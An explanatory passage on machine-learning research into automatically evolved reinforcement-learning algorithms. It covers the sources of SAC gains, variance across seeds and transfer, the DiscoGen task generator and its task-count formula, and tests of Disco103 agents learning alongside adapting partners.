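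Within those single worlds, the method improved the average score in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The median gain for SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous control, was 39.8% when the search started from the researchers' own version. When they started from stronger public versions on nine of the tasks, the median gain was 2.6%. On four of those nine, the program evolved from their own version scored below the unevolved public version. On HalfCheetah, for example, evolution raised the score from 5,094 to 9,054, but the public version started at 11,002. Much of the 39.8% gain therefore came from fixing a weak starting point.

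Some of the gains are also uncertain. In the largest, a robot arm's score on a pushing task rose from 5 to 1,825, but the standard deviation across three seeds was 1,875. On a pick-and-place task, one evolved program scored 2.9, 2,887 and 3.9 with three seeds. A designer would be unwise to use a learning algorithm that works only one time in three, even if its average score is high.

Li and colleagues tested four of the evolved programs on eight tasks they had not evolved on. Three improved performance on six or seven of the tasks. The fourth, which had evolved on a walking task, improved performance on only two. It changed its behaviour after fixed numbers of training steps, which suited the original task. Programs that measured progress as a fraction of total training transferred better to other tasks. Because the programs were ordinary code, the researchers could find this fault by reading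 them. Nearly all of the evolved SAC programs also contained the same change to the handling of large prediction errors, which suggests that some of the improvements are general.

A search that tests programs on more than one problem should find such faults sooner. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, built a generator of tasks for this purpose, called DiscoGen. An AI system develops a learning algorithm on some datasets or environments, then DiscoGen tests the algorithm on others that the system has not seen. If a field has m replaceable parts of an algorithm, d datasets and b software versions, the number of tasks is

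$$6b\,(2^m - 1)\,(3^d - 2^{d+1} + 1)$$

The factor of 6 is three ways of scoring times two kinds of starting code. The middle factor counts the ways to choose at least one part to redesign. The last factor counts the ways to assign each dataset to development, testing or neither, with at least one dataset for development and one for testing. With three parts, four datasets and one version, there are 2,100 tasks. With eight datasets instead of four, there are 254,100.

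DiscoGen offers about 100 billion tasks, but most of them recombine the same datasets and parts, so the total is a poor measure of their variety. The algorithms that AI systems developed often did worse on the hidden tests than on the problems the systems had worked with. When the researchers used DiscoGen to improve the instructions given to such a system, instructions developed on more tasks worked better, even in fields of machine learning that the researchers had held out completely. Baxter's learner benefited from related tasks in a similar way, but here the learner is a system that designs learning algorithms.

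### Learning beside another learner

Most of these methods train one agent in an environment that doesn't learn, but a household robot will live with people who adapt to it. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested an agent learning with Disco103 when its teammate was also learning.

Luo and Li first had to separate the agent's progress from its partner's. Let $F_0$ and $F_T$ be the agent before and after training, $P_0$ and $P_T$ its partner before and after training, and $J$ a pair's score. The team's improvement is $J(F_T, P_T) - J(F_0, P_0)$. To measure the agent's own improvement, they paired the trained agent with the original partner and calculated $J(F_T, P_0) - J(F_0, P_0)$. In a short navigation experiment, the team's score rose by 1.066, while the agent's score with its original partner fell by 0.119. The team's improvement had come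 from the partner and from how the two had adjusted to each other.

In Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen, Disco103 cooperated better with unfamiliar partners than MAPPO, a standard algorithm for training teams. MAPPO's agents scored 18.49 with the partners they had trained beside but only 2.99 with unfamiliar ones, a failure that testing with familiar partners alone would have missed. Disco103's agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners. MAPPO's agents had learned habits that suited one partner, and with new partners they collided or blocked each other 28% of the time, compared with 13% for Disco103.

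Luo and Li also compared partners that learned from working with the agent to partners that learned separately. In long navigation runs, agents completed 56% of tasks with unfamiliar partners if their training partner learned separately, and 46% if it learned with them. Separate learning worked worse in a flocking task, where simulated robots shelter one another from the wind. With separate learning, Disco103's score fell further as the robots' physical effect on one another grew stronger, but it stayed almost constant when the partners learned together. Luo and Li call their findings laws, which is too strong for results from a few simulated tasks. But the opposite results in navigation and flocking show that engineers need to know how a robot's partners will affect each other before choosing how to train them.
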